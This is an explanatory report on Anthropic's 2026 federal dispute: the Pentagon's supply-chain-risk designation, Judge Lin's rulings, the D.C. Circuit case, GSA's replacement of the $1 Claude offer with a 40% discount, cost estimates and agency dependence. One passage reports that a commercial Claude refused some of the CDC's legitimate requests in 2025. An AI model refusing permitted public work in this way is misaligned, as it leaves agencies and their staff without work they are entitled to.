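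A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that the department would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He added that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. In its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026), Anthropic said that neither the department nor the White House had contacted it directly about the state of the negotiations.

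The order to civilian agencies is the hardest part to justify. Lin observed that it would stop even the National Endowment for the Arts from using Claude to design its website. Most offices that could buy Claude for $1 had no use for autonomous weapons, and their staff mainly wanted help with documents. If the Defense Department was worried about a supplier interfering in its operations, removing Claude from the Treasury wouldn't have helped.

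### What civilian agencies did

The same day, GSA sided with Trump against what it called "attempts to politicize" national security work and told agencies that USAi would immediately suspend all Anthropic models. It also removed Anthropic from the Schedule, so agencies could no longer place new $1 orders through Carahsoft.

Agencies that already had Claude responded at different speeds. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) summarises the government's internal records of what several of them did.

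| Agency | Response |
|---|---|
| Office of Personnel Management | Blocked access to Claude immediately |
| Health and Human Services | Announced that it would disable Claude, and told staff on 2 March to look for alternatives |
| Veterans Affairs | Suspended Claude for Government on 3 March "until further guidance is received" |
| Treasury | Announced on 2 March that it was ending all use, and removed the models by the end of the week |
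| State Department | Told staff to cancel everything with Anthropic, including its work as a subcontractor |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Refused a request to authorise Claude on 28 February |
| National Nuclear Security Administration | Paused work that used Claude and sent Anthropic stop-work orders |
| Homeland Security | Told staff to set up firewalls to block Anthropic's tools |

The health department's decision probably affected the most people, since all its staff had access to Claude for Government. Veterans Affairs had the same product. Neither department is confirmed as a customer of the $1 offer, but both cases show that staff at an agency that took the offer could lose Claude within days, for reasons unrelated to their work or to how well Claude did it.

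Some agencies seem to have done nothing. Anthropic conceded that it had no evidence of action by the Social Security Administration, the Federal Reserve Board or the National Endowment for the Arts.

Oddly, the Defense Department, whose complaint had led to the withdrawal, gave its own offices 180 days to remove Claude, while the personnel office cut it off at once.

### The March injunction

Anthropic sued GSA and other agencies on 9 March in the federal district court in San Francisco (*Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*, No. 26-cv-01996-RFL). On 26 March, Judge Lin granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that protects one side until the court reaches a final decision. To get it, Anthropic had to show that it would probably win and would otherwise suffer harm that money couldn't repair.

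Lin's first reason was freedom of speech. The First Amendment generally prevents officials from punishing someone for speaking about a public issue, and Anthropic had spoken publicly about the limits it wanted. The government didn't dispute that its measures would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, so the main question was motive. Lin cited Hegseth's attack on Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric" and an internal memorandum in which Michael wrote that the company was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

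The government replied that refusing contract terms is conduct, which the First Amendment doesn't protect in the same way. It also said it wouldn't have taken the measures if Anthropic had accepted the terms. Lin thought the government instead had to show that it would have taken the same measures if Anthropic had refused quietly. She doubted it, because the department had worked under the same limits for about a year without calling Anthropic a risk.

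The government's argument has some support, because Hegseth threatened the ban on 24 February, two days before Amodei publicly refused, and tied it to the contract terms. But the dispute had already been in the news for weeks, and Amodei had published a long essay in January calling for firm limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. A disagreement over contract terms also doesn't explain why officials went so much further than ending the contract.

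Lin's second reason was due process, the constitutional requirement of fair procedure. The government had barred Anthropic from all federal work without telling it why or letting it respond first. Government lawyers said a hearing afterwards could be enough when officials need to act quickly. Lin found no sign of urgency, since the department planned to take six months to remove Claude.

Lin's third reason concerned only the Defense Department, which had relied partly on 10 U.S.C. § 3252, a law about the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage national security systems. No one had ever applied it to an American company. Michael argued that AI is hard to inspect and that Anthropic could hide something harmful in an update. Lin replied that the same was true of most technology suppliers, and that a company preparing for sabotage would be unlikely to argue openly about a contract. She also found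 that Hegseth had probably not made the required reasoned decision that milder measures wouldn't work.

This law couldn't have justified GSA's actions in any case, because it gives the defence secretary no power over what other agencies buy.

In its evidence of financial harm, Anthropic also said that before 2026 began, it had expected its public-sector business to reach several hundred million dollars in annual recurring revenue that year. That revenue grew fourfold between December and the end of January, and the company projected that it would reach billions within five years. These figures include defence and other paid work, so they don't show what Anthropic expected from the agencies paying $1. But they help explain why the company would accept a loss to gain more government users.

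Lin's injunction restored the situation that existed before the president's post, but it didn't require any agency to buy or use Claude. An agency could still drop it for an ordinary reason, such as preferring another product. The government had asked for a bond in case the order made it spend money on technology it didn't want, and Lin set the bond at $100.

### The April restoration and the dollar offer

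Lin delayed the injunction for seven days to give the government time to seek help from a higher court. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ to Appeal Court Order Halting Trump's Ban on Anthropic AI* (2026) reports that the Justice Department filed notice of an appeal on 2 April. The department didn't ask the appeals court for an emergency stay.

The next day, GSA withdrew its February announcement. It said it would put Anthropic's models back on the Schedule and in its services for other agencies, and offer them to its own staff in GSA Chat. GSA cited the injunction as its reason and didn't say it had changed its mind about Anthropic.

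GSA's April notice doesn't mention the $1 price, but the offer clearly survived. By 7 May GSA was listing it again with the original end date of 10 August, and it would probably have set a new date if it had ended the deal and negotiated another. For buyers, the offer was therefore suspended for five weeks, whatever its formal status. GSA didn't initially extend the offer to make up for those weeks, but later extensions added more time than buyers had lost.

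What happened to existing orders is less clear. Several agencies cut off access, but that is different from cancelling a contract. Government lawyers later argued that Anthropic's federal contracts hadn't been terminated. Lin answered that her injunction was the reason, so the fact that the contracts remained in place doesn't show what would have happened without it.

After the restoration, each agency still had to reverse its own decision before using Claude again, and agencies that had moved to another product could stay with it. The State Department, for example, had already switched its in-house chatbot to an OpenAI model. Anthropic later reported rapid growth in Claude for Government since February, which suggests that enough agencies returned or joined to outweigh any that left.

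### The August judgment

Lin made her final decision on 27 August, after five more months of evidence. She ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims and granted a permanent injunction.

The government's case had weakened. In March, Michael had warned that Anthropic might shut off or alter Claude during a military operation. A week later he discussed only the risk from updates. By the summer, government lawyers had stopped arguing that Anthropic could reach a model already in use, and they accepted that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect. Their remaining argument was that the department couldn't trust Anthropic not to tamper with a future version.

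Officials' behaviour made that fear hard to believe. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a risk, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, its new model for cybersecurity and other advanced work. Around the same time, news outlets reported that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using it.

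The government argued that continuing to negotiate proved it wasn't punishing Anthropic for its speech. Lin concluded the opposite, that officials wanted to make a public example of the company and would then have quietly signed a deal. Her reading fits the evidence better, since a department that really feared sabotage by Anthropic would hardly have been close to signing a new contract with it.

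Government lawyers also pointed to a problem in 2025 at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where a commercial version of Claude had refused some of the agency's requests. Lin found that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix this and that nothing suggested malice. The incident is poor evidence of a threat to national security, but it shows civilian buyers that a supplier's safety limits can get in the way of legitimate public work even when there is no dispute about weapons.

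GSA also lost. It and seven other civilian agencies said they had only been choosing between optional AI models, which they called "internal IT housekeeping". Lin rejected this because agency after agency had said it was carrying out the president's directive. She found that they had no legal authority to cut off Anthropic in this way. Five other agencies, including the health department and Veterans Affairs, won on the claim about legal authority because their measures may have been temporary, but they lost on free speech and due process.

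Lin held that Anthropic hadn't shown that the president had no power to order such a ban. Her ruling against the ban rests on its motive and the lack of fair procedure, so a future president might still be able to tell agencies to stop using a product for a legitimate reason, after giving the company a chance to respond.

Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reported that the government was expected to fight the judgment. The government's earlier appeal against the March injunction was then on hold. Both sides had asked the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for California, to wait for a ruling in a related case in Washington.

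### The Pentagon's separate ban

That related case exists because Hegseth used two laws. On 4 March, Anthropic received two letters designating it a supply chain risk. Lin dealt with the one based on § 3252. The other was based on 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of a 2018 law on the security of federal supply chains, and Anthropic challenged it in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

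The table shows where each measure stood in late November 2026.

| Measure | Whom it affected | Result in court |
|---|---|---|
| President's directive | All federal agencies | Lin blocked agencies from carrying it out |
| Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings with Anthropic | Any company doing business with the military | Lin ruled it unlawful, and the government conceded that no statute authorised it |
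| Designation under § 3252 | Suppliers to defence national security systems | Lin ruled it unlawful |
| Designation under § 4713 | The Defense Department and contractors working for it | The D.C. Circuit upheld it, and Anthropic asked for a rehearing |

The D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to the government from the start. On 8 April it refused to pause the designation while it considered the case. The judges accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). But they described this as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*. They weighed it against the danger of judges managing how the military gets vital AI technology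 during a war.

The court upheld the designation by 2–1 on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the department had "ample support" for treating the continued use of Claude in its systems as a national security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

The two courts ruled on different measures, so both rulings can stand. The D.C. Circuit considered only whether the department could keep Claude out of its own supply chain. Lin also considered a ban covering the whole civilian government, which is much harder to defend on military grounds. But the judges disagreed about the department's explanation, which Lin thought was a pretext and the D.C. Circuit majority accepted.

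The technology industry has reason to worry about the September ruling. The Computer & Communications Industry Association objected in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what can count as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their position. A company negotiating with the Defense Department now has to consider that it might lose more than the contract under discussion if it refuses.

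On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argued that the majority had given the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, and that the department had not given Anthropic the notice the law requires. It also pointed to the conflict with Lin's judgment.

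By 20 November, the court had not decided whether to rehear the case. Morse (2026) predicted that day, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, that it probably would, noting that it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are few to base a prediction on, and Anthropic could still lose after a rehearing.

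None of this stopped civilian agencies from ordering Claude. GSA signed a new agreement with Anthropic in October, while the company was still in a dispute with the Pentagon. FedScoop described Anthropic's relationship with officials elsewhere in the government as apparently solid.

### GSA's proposed clause for AI suppliers

Lin's rulings left GSA free to set general conditions for AI contracts. The agency has proposed a standard contract clause for AI suppliers that includes terms on permitted uses. GSA revised the draft and heard objections to it at a listening session in July 2026. If the final version required suppliers to allow any lawful use, they would have to grant essentially the same permission that Anthropic refused to give the Defense Department.

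A general clause would be easier to defend in court than the February ban. Because it would apply to every AI supplier, a company would struggle to show that GSA was punishing it for its opinions. Lin herself wrote that the government may choose contractors whose views on AI in warfare match its own. But the result for Anthropic could be similar, since under a strict version it would have to give up either its two limits or its place on the Schedule.

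Most civilian agencies would gain little from such a clause, because they have no plans for autonomous weapons. Anthropic's limit on mass surveillance is a more realistic concern, since it could affect work that some of them might want to do. Customs and Border Protection, for example, is part of Homeland Security, a civilian department, and had listed Anthropic among its AI suppliers before the ban.

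## What replaced the dollar price, and what do agencies pay now?

A 40% discount on usage replaced the $1 price at the end of October 2026. Agencies now pay for the text Claude reads and writes, so the cost depends on how their staff use Claude. At current prices, an office worker who chats with Claude might use about $3 worth a month, and a programmer who gives it long tasks might use about $180. Agencies may also pay a monthly fee for each account. Anthropic estimates that the discount will save the government $1 billion, which would require governments to buy a great deal of usage.

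### The end of the $1 price

By late August, GSA and Carahsoft had moved the offer's end date from 10 August 2026 to 30 September, the last day of the federal budget year. GSA listed the same end date for ChatGPT and Gemini at the time. FedScoop reported in August that GSA had not answered several requests for comment on what would happen next.

On 17 September, GSA changed the date on its website again, to 31 October. Will noted that this came a week after OpenAI's new agreement. GSA didn't explain the extra month, but it was probably still negotiating with Anthropic.

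Early customers benefited from the extensions. An agency that ordered in August 2025 could have had Claude for more than 14 months, apart from the five weeks in 2026 when GSA withdrew it. But the repeated changes made it hard for agencies to plan. GSA and Anthropic announced the new terms on Tuesday 27 October, and the $1 price ended that Saturday, so agencies had three full working days to decide whether to start paying.

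### The October 2026 agreement

The new agreement covers Claude Enterprise, Claude for Government and the API, which the $1 offer had almost certainly left out. Agencies don't have to commit to a minimum spend. They can buy through the Schedule or directly from Anthropic, and Anthropic said the discount would extend to purchases through cloud providers "in the coming months". It also promised a programme to help agencies deploy Claude.

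*Anthropic gives US governments 40% off Claude in a new GSA deal* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the discount applies to all Claude models available to the government, so agencies are no longer limited to Haiku and Sonnet, though the more capable models cost more.

State, local, tribal and territorial governments also get the discount. The agreement lowers their price, since they had previously paid standard prices, but greatly raises it for federal agencies that had been paying $1.

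The agreement runs for 27 months, until 31 January 2029. GSA lists all federal agencies as eligible, although the Pentagon's separate ban on Anthropic was still in force in late November.

It is unclear whether agencies also have to pay for each account. Commercial customers pay $20 per person per month for Claude Enterprise, with a minimum of 20 accounts, according to Runbear, a software company. Anthropic's *How am I billed for my Enterprise plan?* says this fee covers access to Claude but not usage. GSA says agencies will pay only for what they use, which suggests it negotiated the fee away. But GSA describes the discount as applying to tokens, and Anthropic's announcement doesn't mention waiving the fee.

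It is also unclear how the 40% discount applies to Claude for Government. The 2026 list price of $60 per person per month included usage up to a limit, so there was no separate token charge to reduce. If the discount applies to the whole fee, the price is $36. Neither Anthropic nor GSA has said that it does, and GSA's buying guide lists only Claude Enterprise. An agency that needs Claude for Government should ask for a quote that shows how the discount applies.

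### Price protections and reporting duties

The agreement fixes the discount but apparently not the list price, which Anthropic sets and could raise before 2029. Raising it by two-thirds would cancel out the discount.

Prices have recently fallen. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists that model at 20% below its predecessor's price. The current Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models are also cheaper than the older versions listed in Puter's *Claude API Pricing*, a guide for software developers. Haiku's price has fallen by 90%. An agency could still pay more if it moves to a more expensive model or if a new model uses more tokens for the same task.

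According to Bot Mutiny's *GSA OneGov Agreement With OpenAI* (2026), GSA's OneGov listing for ChatGPT includes "most-favored pricing protections". Such a clause usually means the seller can't give a comparable customer a lower price. OpenAI must also give GSA data on usage and savings, and the two will review progress after a year.

Neither Anthropic's announcement nor GSA's buying guide mentions any of these terms for Claude. GSA may well have asked for them, since the two agreements are otherwise similar, but agencies shouldn't assume it got them. The duty to report usage would be especially valuable, because GSA published no usage data for the earlier AI deals.

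### What OpenAI and Google charge

On 10 September, OpenAI agreed to the terms that replaced its $1 price, about seven weeks before Anthropic did. The table compares the terms as of late November 2026.

| | Claude | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 40% off tokens | 50% off tokens | $0.47 per agency |
| End date | 31 January 2029 | 31 December 2028 | 28 February 2027 |
| Fee per account | Unclear | Waived | None announced |
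| Minimum spending | None | None | None announced |
| State and local buyers | Yes | Yes | No |

OpenAI's terms look better on paper. Besides giving a larger discount, OpenAI waived a licence fee of $15 per person per month and offered some access to Daybreak, its cybersecurity platform, at half price, according to *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028* (Will, 2026). GSA also explicitly ruled out a platform-access fee.

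But a larger discount doesn't always mean a lower bill. If Claude and ChatGPT had the same list price and used the same number of tokens, ChatGPT would cost a sixth less. If Claude needed a quarter fewer tokens than ChatGPT to do the same work, Claude would cost less. An agency can find out which is cheaper only by trying both on its own tasks.

Google has kept its introductory price for now, but the end date has changed several times. GSA listed it as 31 December 2026 in May and as 30 September by late August. Google then extended the offer to 15 November. On 17 November, two days after the offer had expired, GSA's website showed a second extension, to the end of February (Will, 2026, *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*). Neither Google nor GSA commented.

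xAI's and Perplexity's cheap offers run until March 2027. Google, xAI and Perplexity may switch to charging for usage too, but none had announced such a change by late November.

Agencies now also pay for USAi, GSA's AI platform, according to a 2 September report, *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says* (Will, 2026). They pay a platform fee plus the cost of what they use, and GSA aims to pass on the discounts it has negotiated through OneGov.

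### How charging by use works

Under consumption-based pricing, an agency pays for each token that goes into or comes out of the model. A token is about three-quarters of an English word, so a 750-word memo is roughly 1,000 tokens.

Input tokens include the user's question, any attached documents and the instructions the software sends with them. They also include the earlier conversation, which the model must process again to answer the next question. Output tokens are the text the model produces, including any reasoning it writes before its answer. For current Claude models, an output token costs five times as much as an input token.

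The table shows Anthropic's list prices per million tokens, with the 40% discount applied.

| Model | Input, list price | Input, discounted | Output, list price | Output, discounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 | $8.00 | $4.80 | $40.00 | $24.00 |
| Opus 5.5 | $4.00 | $2.40 | $20.00 | $12.00 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | $2.00 | $1.20 | $10.00 | $6.00 |
| Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 | $0.06 | $0.50 | $0.30 |

Haiku's price applies to inputs of up to 100,000 tokens. Anthropic charges 10% more for Fable 5.2 if a customer needs all processing to happen in the United States, as some agencies might.

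An agency's choice of model affects what it pays much more than the discount does. Fable costs 80 times as much per token as Haiku. Anthropic suggests starting with Opus, which costs half as much as Fable, for most everyday coding and office work.

### A month's bill for an office worker

Suppose an office worker asks Claude 20 questions a day for 20 working days, or 400 questions a month. Each question averages 3,000 input tokens, including the earlier conversation and some attached text, and each answer is 500 output tokens, or about 375 words. The worker then uses 1.2 million input tokens and 200,000 output tokens a month.

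| Model | Bill at list price | Bill after the discount |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | $0.22 | $0.13 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | $4.40 | $2.64 |
| Opus 5.5 | $8.80 | $5.28 |
| Fable 5.2 | $17.60 | $10.56 |

Each question costs about two-thirds of a cent with Sonnet. Long documents raise the cost. If the worker attaches a 60,000-token report and asks ten questions about it in one conversation, the software sends at least 600,000 input tokens, which cost 72 cents unless it can reuse a stored copy of the report.

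These amounts are so small that the possible account fee matters more than the discount. With a $20 monthly fee, the discount would cut the Sonnet user's bill from $24.40 to $22.64, or 7%. If Anthropic has waived the fee, the agency pays $2.64. For 10,000 such workers, the fee would add $2.4 million a year.

### A month's bill for a programmer

Programmers can use far more tokens because they run Claude as an agent, which carries out a task in many steps without waiting for instructions. At each step, the agent sends the model the files it has read and its work so far, so an agency may pay dozens of times to process a file that the agent opened once.

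With prompt caching, Anthropic stores text that the model has already processed and charges much less to reuse it. For Fable 5.2, ordinary input costs $8 per million tokens, while storing new text costs $10 at the cheaper of two rates and reusing it costs $0.20.

In this example, a programmer gives an agent five tasks a day for 20 days, or 100 a month. Each task takes 40 steps. The text sent to the model grows steadily to 100,000 tokens over the task and averages 50,000 per step, so a task involves 2 million input tokens, of which 1.9 million were already sent in earlier steps. The agent also writes 1,000 tokens at each step.

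| Type of token | Tokens per month | List price per million | Bill at list price | Bill after the discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored text used again | 190 million | $0.20 | $38 | $22.80 |
| New text to store | 10 million | $10 | $100 | $60 |
| Output | 4 million | $40 | $160 | $96 |
| Total | 204 million | | $298 | $178.80 |

Without caching, the same work would cost $1,056 after the discount. Anthropic charges half as much for new input, storage and output with Opus 5.5. If reusing stored text also costs half as much, the bill would be about $89.

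An agency with 9,500 such office workers using Sonnet and 500 such programmers would pay $114,480 a month for usage, or about $1.4 million a year. The programmers, who make up 5% of the staff, would account for 78% of the usage bill. Fees of $20 per account a month, if they apply, would add $2.4 million a year.

### Will the agreement save $1 billion?

Anthropic wrote that the discounts "are estimated to save the government $1 billion". It didn't explain how the estimate was calculated, what period it covered or how much of the saving would go to state and local governments.

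If the whole $1 billion comes from the 40% discount, governments would have to use $2.5 billion worth of Claude at list price and pay $1.5 billion for it. Over 27 months, that averages about $93 million a month at list price, or $56 million after the discount.

Ordinary chat couldn't produce that much usage. It would take about 21 million Sonnet users like the one above, at $4.40 a month each. OpenAI says its own agreement, which is open to the same kinds of governments, expands access to about 23 million people. Nearly all of them would have to use Claude every working day.

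Including programmers makes the estimate more realistic. The mixed agency above uses about $19 worth of Claude per person per month at list price. Governments would reach $93 million a month if 4.9 million people, about a fifth of the 23 million, used Claude in that pattern. Automated work through the API, such as sorting applications or checking records, could add a lot of usage without adding users.

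A total of $1.5 billion over 27 months is about $670 million a year. That is in line with the public-sector revenue Anthropic projected in its lawsuit, though that projection included defence work.

The estimate is therefore possible, but it is closer to a sales forecast than a measure of savings. It depends on governments using much more Claude than they probably do now. It also apparently measures savings against list prices, as GSA's earlier figures did. If governments could have negotiated a 20% discount on their own, the agreement would save them $500 million on the same usage, and they would still spend $1.5 billion on a product that federal agencies had been getting for $1.

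### Are the bills too hard to predict?

An agency's bill at $1 was the same however much its staff used Claude. Under the new agreement, the agency pays for heavy use.

The research firms Gartner and Forrester, which advise companies on technology, have criticised this kind of pricing. Gartner says it makes costs hard to predict because AI companies aren't transparent about how they count and bill tokens, according to FedScoop. In June 2026, Gartner predicted that AI coding would cost more than the average developer's salary by 2028. Tracy Woo, an analyst at Forrester, warned in August that "a small group of power users can drive a disproportionate share of costs".

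Woo's warning applies to the example agency. If another 500 of its office workers started running agents the way its programmers do, its monthly usage bill would rise by 77%, to about $203,000, with no additional staff.

Gartner's prediction is harder to believe at these prices. A programmer earning $120,000 a year would have to use about 56 times as many tokens as the one in the example before the discounted bill matched their salary. But the prediction isn't absurd, because one person can now start a very large amount of work. Anthropic advertises Fable 5.2 as able to coordinate hundreds of subagents, each handling part of a job. If a programmer's request started 500 subagents, and each did one task of the size assumed above, the request would cost $894, five times the programmer's normal monthly bill.

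An unexpected bill is also a bigger problem for an agency than for most companies, because of the Antideficiency Act.

GSA says the price "scales with actual use". An agency doesn't pay for people who never open Claude, which is an advantage when many employees ignore new software. If 2,000 of 10,000 office workers use Sonnet as in the example, the agency pays $5,280 a month for usage. At Claude for Government's list price of $60 per person, accounts for all 10,000 would cost $600,000. The advantage shrinks if the agency also has to pay a fee for every account.

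Laura Stanton, the acting commissioner of GSA's Federal Acquisition Service, described charging by use as the "next logical step" after the trial offers, as agencies make AI part of their regular work. When Anthropic's older Enterprise customers renew, the company is also moving them to plans that charge for every token, so GSA might have struggled to get a flat price even if it had wanted one.

GSA warns in its guide that usage costs "can grow quickly" and tells agencies to set usage limits and review consumption reports regularly. It also recommends a small trial, which would give an agency its own figures for tokens per person instead of assumptions like the ones above.

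Spending limits can solve most of the budget problem. If the example agency could cap usage at $10 a month for each office worker and $300 for each programmer, it would never pay more than $245,000 a month for usage, about twice what it expects to spend. It could set that amount aside and use the reports to see who was approaching a limit.

The drawback is that Claude stops working for someone who reaches the cap, perhaps in the middle of an important job. A manager then has to decide whether the work is worth more money. Agencies didn't have to make that decision at $1, but they can now compare a task's cost with its value.

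## Did the offer make agencies dependent on Claude?

The $1 offer probably made some agencies reluctant to give up Claude, but there is little sign that it left them unable to. No agency had to renew, cheap alternatives were available, and several agencies stopped using Claude within days of President Trump banning it in February 2026. The best evidence of dependence comes from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which said in October 2026 that it planned to keep buying Claude without an open competition.

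### Contracts, technology and habits

An agency can become dependent on a supplier in several ways, and each would look different in practice.

| Type of dependence | What makes leaving hard | How it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Contractual | A commitment to keep paying, or a penalty for stopping | The agency pays for Claude after it has stopped wanting it |
| Technical | Software built around Claude, saved projects and prompts, or no security approval for another chatbot | Switching takes months or needs its own budget |
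| Behavioural | Staff know Claude and don't want to learn another tool | Staff keep asking for Claude when a similar tool is cheaper |

The offer did not contractually require agencies to keep using Claude. GSA (2025) offered agencies up to a year of access and announced no obligation to continue. The agreement that replaced the $1 price has no minimum purchase, so even an agency that has started paying can stop.

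Technical dependence was probably limited too. The offer almost certainly excluded the API, so agencies couldn't use the offer to build Claude into their own software, which is usually the hardest use to undo. Staff may have saved prompts and projects. Prompts in ordinary language work in any chatbot, but a project with many documents would take longer to rebuild.

Security approval is a bigger obstacle. Ryan Palmer, who leads AI architecture at GSA, said in October 2026 that getting an authority to operate can take months, FedScoop reported. An agency using Claude would face that wait before it could switch, unless it had already approved ChatGPT or Gemini.

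### Tillipman's argument about habits

In August 2026, as the offers neared their end, FedScoop reported that Jessica Tillipman, the procurement law scholar who had criticised the low entry prices, thought the deals may not tie agencies to one product technically, but that behavioural lock-in already exists. She said most people stay with the tool they have because it's "just such a pain to migrate", and that she would "weep" if she had to destroy the Claude account that holds her projects.

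Tillipman had made a similar case in a paper that March. She argued that an agency that switches has to unwind "months of institutional dependency" as well as pay for a new licence. She advised agencies to secure good terms and prepare to walk away before the promotional prices ended.

FedScoop also warned that staff who lose an approved chatbot might turn to unapproved ones. It cited a Thomson Reuters study in which 27% of government professionals said they used AI tools that their organisation hadn't sanctioned. That shows many staff are willing to ignore the rules, but not that they do so because they lost an approved chatbot, which some may never have had.

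Tillipman's argument is plausible, but it rests on general experience rather than data about federal workers. An employee with saved projects also probably depends on Claude more than one who occasionally asks it to shorten an email.

People may also get used to chatbots in general rather than to Claude. Geoffrey Sage, a procurement official at NASA, called AI a "necessity" at an event in August, according to FedScoop. An agency that can't easily go without a chatbot can still bargain if it has several to choose from.

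Mike Horton, the former Transportation Department official, had also predicted that agencies would get locked in. Greg Barbaccia was less worried. He expected renewal prices to reflect agencies' usage and welcomed this as "fact-based pricing". But a company would also learn from usage data which agencies relied on it most.

GSA didn't answer FedScoop's questions about renewals. Its IT products director, Birgit Smeltzer, said publicly on 13 August that some companies had agreed to extensions and others were preparing new offers. She also said prices would "eventually increase". Her colleague Laura Stanton repeated GSA's general case for the government buying as a single customer. Neither official discussed staff habits in the remarks FedScoop quoted.

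The October agreement partly tested Tillipman's warning that agencies' leverage "will not survive renewal". GSA still obtained a 40% discount after more than a year of nearly free use. State and local governments, which had never been eligible for the $1 price, got the same discount. Federal agencies therefore didn't get worse terms than new customers, which suggests that Anthropic may not have been exploiting their dependence. But GSA might have negotiated a larger discount if agencies hadn't already been using Claude.

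### The weeks without Claude

The ban in February 2026 forced agencies to find out how hard it was to stop using Claude. On Friday 27 February, HHS's deputy chief AI officer, Arman Sharma, warned staff that the department would soon disable Claude, according to Fierce Biotech's *HHS bans Claude AI tool*. Staff lost access the following Monday.

HHS could do this over a weekend because it already had an alternative. Alder reported that it had given staff ChatGPT a couple of months before Claude.

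The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), part of HHS, had a harder job because it had used Claude in its own chatbot, Elsa, and had to start moving Elsa to Google's Gemini. One FDA employee said the ban would "basically wipe out 18 months of efforts", according to NOTUS's *HHS Tells Employees to Stop Using Anthropic’s Claude*. But those 18 months began around September 2024, almost a year before the $1 offer opened, so most of that work can't have resulted from the offer.

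The State Department, which moved its chatbot to an OpenAI model, was a paying customer. Its Bureau of Consular Affairs had placed an $18,960 order with Anthropic in February, according to Washington Technology's *Agencies begin to shed Anthropic contracts following Trump’s directive* (2026).

These cases show that agencies could leave when the president ordered them to, but not that they would leave by choice, say to save money. The ban was also a poor test of whether staff had formed habits around using Claude, since those at HHS had had it for less than three months. No agency seems to have published what the switch cost or how much work it delayed.

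### The health department's award

HHS later went back to Claude, and by October 2026 it was arguing that no other product would meet its needs. On 19 October it published a notice that it intended to buy Claude services from Anthropic without an open competition. FedScoop's *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition* (2026) reports that the department called this a "limited continuity of services award" that would last while it prepared a competition.

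The department listed its needs as chat, drafting, summarising, data analysis, access to applications and administrative controls. It said only Claude could meet these needs, because Claude is Anthropic's own family of models and the requirement was "continuity of the existing Claude deployment".

This reasoning is nearly circular, because once HHS defines its need as Claude, only Anthropic can supply it. Other companies' chatbots can do most of what the department listed, and HHS had told its staff in March to use them.

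Tillipman told FedScoop that the notice looked like an admission of dependence, and summed up HHS's attitude as "this is going to be a pain, so let's just keep it going". She said that if switching was too difficult or expensive, HHS had negotiated poorly despite the warnings. She also questioned whether it could justify skipping competition for fairly general chatbot services.

A more sympathetic explanation is that HHS wanted to avoid a gap in access. When it published the notice, the $1 price had 12 days left and GSA hadn't announced a replacement. Without some kind of temporary contract, staff might have lost Claude for the second time in a year. GSA announced the 40% discount eight days after the notice.

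But HHS had long known that the offer would end. In a request for information open in June 2026, it had already asked companies about contract structures and "transition strategies" for a future department-wide agreement. Under federal competition law, an agency generally can't use its own lack of planning as a reason to avoid competition.

HHS said it would eventually choose suppliers through a multiple-award blanket purchase agreement, which would let it order repeatedly from several companies. FedScoop couldn't tell whether the competition for that agreement had started. If HHS completes it, the dependence may be temporary.

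Cheap access probably contributed to HHS's planned no-bid award to Anthropic. HHS gave Claude to all its staff after Anthropic made the $1 offer, and *HHS plans no-bid enterprise AI deal with Anthropic* (Bruce, 2026) described the award as a way to keep Claude running when the offer expired. FedScoop was more cautious, because the notice didn't specify which agreements the award would continue. Still, without the offer, HHS would have had to pay millions of dollars a year to give everyone Claude at the list price. It might well have started with a smaller group, which would have been easier to move to another product.

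FedScoop's report gives no value for the award, and neither HHS nor Anthropic answered its questions. The cost could vary widely with pricing and use. At its list price of $60 per person per month, Claude for Government would cost $3.6 million a month for 60,000 people, roughly the workforce HHS was aiming for in 2025. If they all made light use of the mid-sized Sonnet model at October's discounted token prices, with no account fee, the bill would be about $160,000 a month.

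The award is evidence of dependence, but it's hard to say how strong. HHS was willing to pay and to put up with criticism to avoid a disruption it had already been through once. It may also have thought Claude was better than the tools its staff used in March.

### Rival chatbots and USAi

Competitors' low prices limited how dependent agencies could become on Claude. Google, xAI and Perplexity were still charging less than $1 per agency in late November 2026, so an agency that had taken only Claude could try another chatbot at almost no cost, apart from the security review.

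GSA's own platform, USAi, offers models from several suppliers, which gave agencies another way to avoid relying on one company. Palmer argued that it spares agencies months of work and stops them from "solving the same problems over and over" in separate pilot projects. Agencies on USAi should also find it easier to change models, since they don't need a new contract each time.

GSA didn't respond when Will asked for details of the charges it introduced for USAi in September 2026, so it's unclear how much more the platform costs than buying Claude directly. The fee may be worth it for an agency that expects to change models often, but it's harder to justify for one that is happy with Claude.

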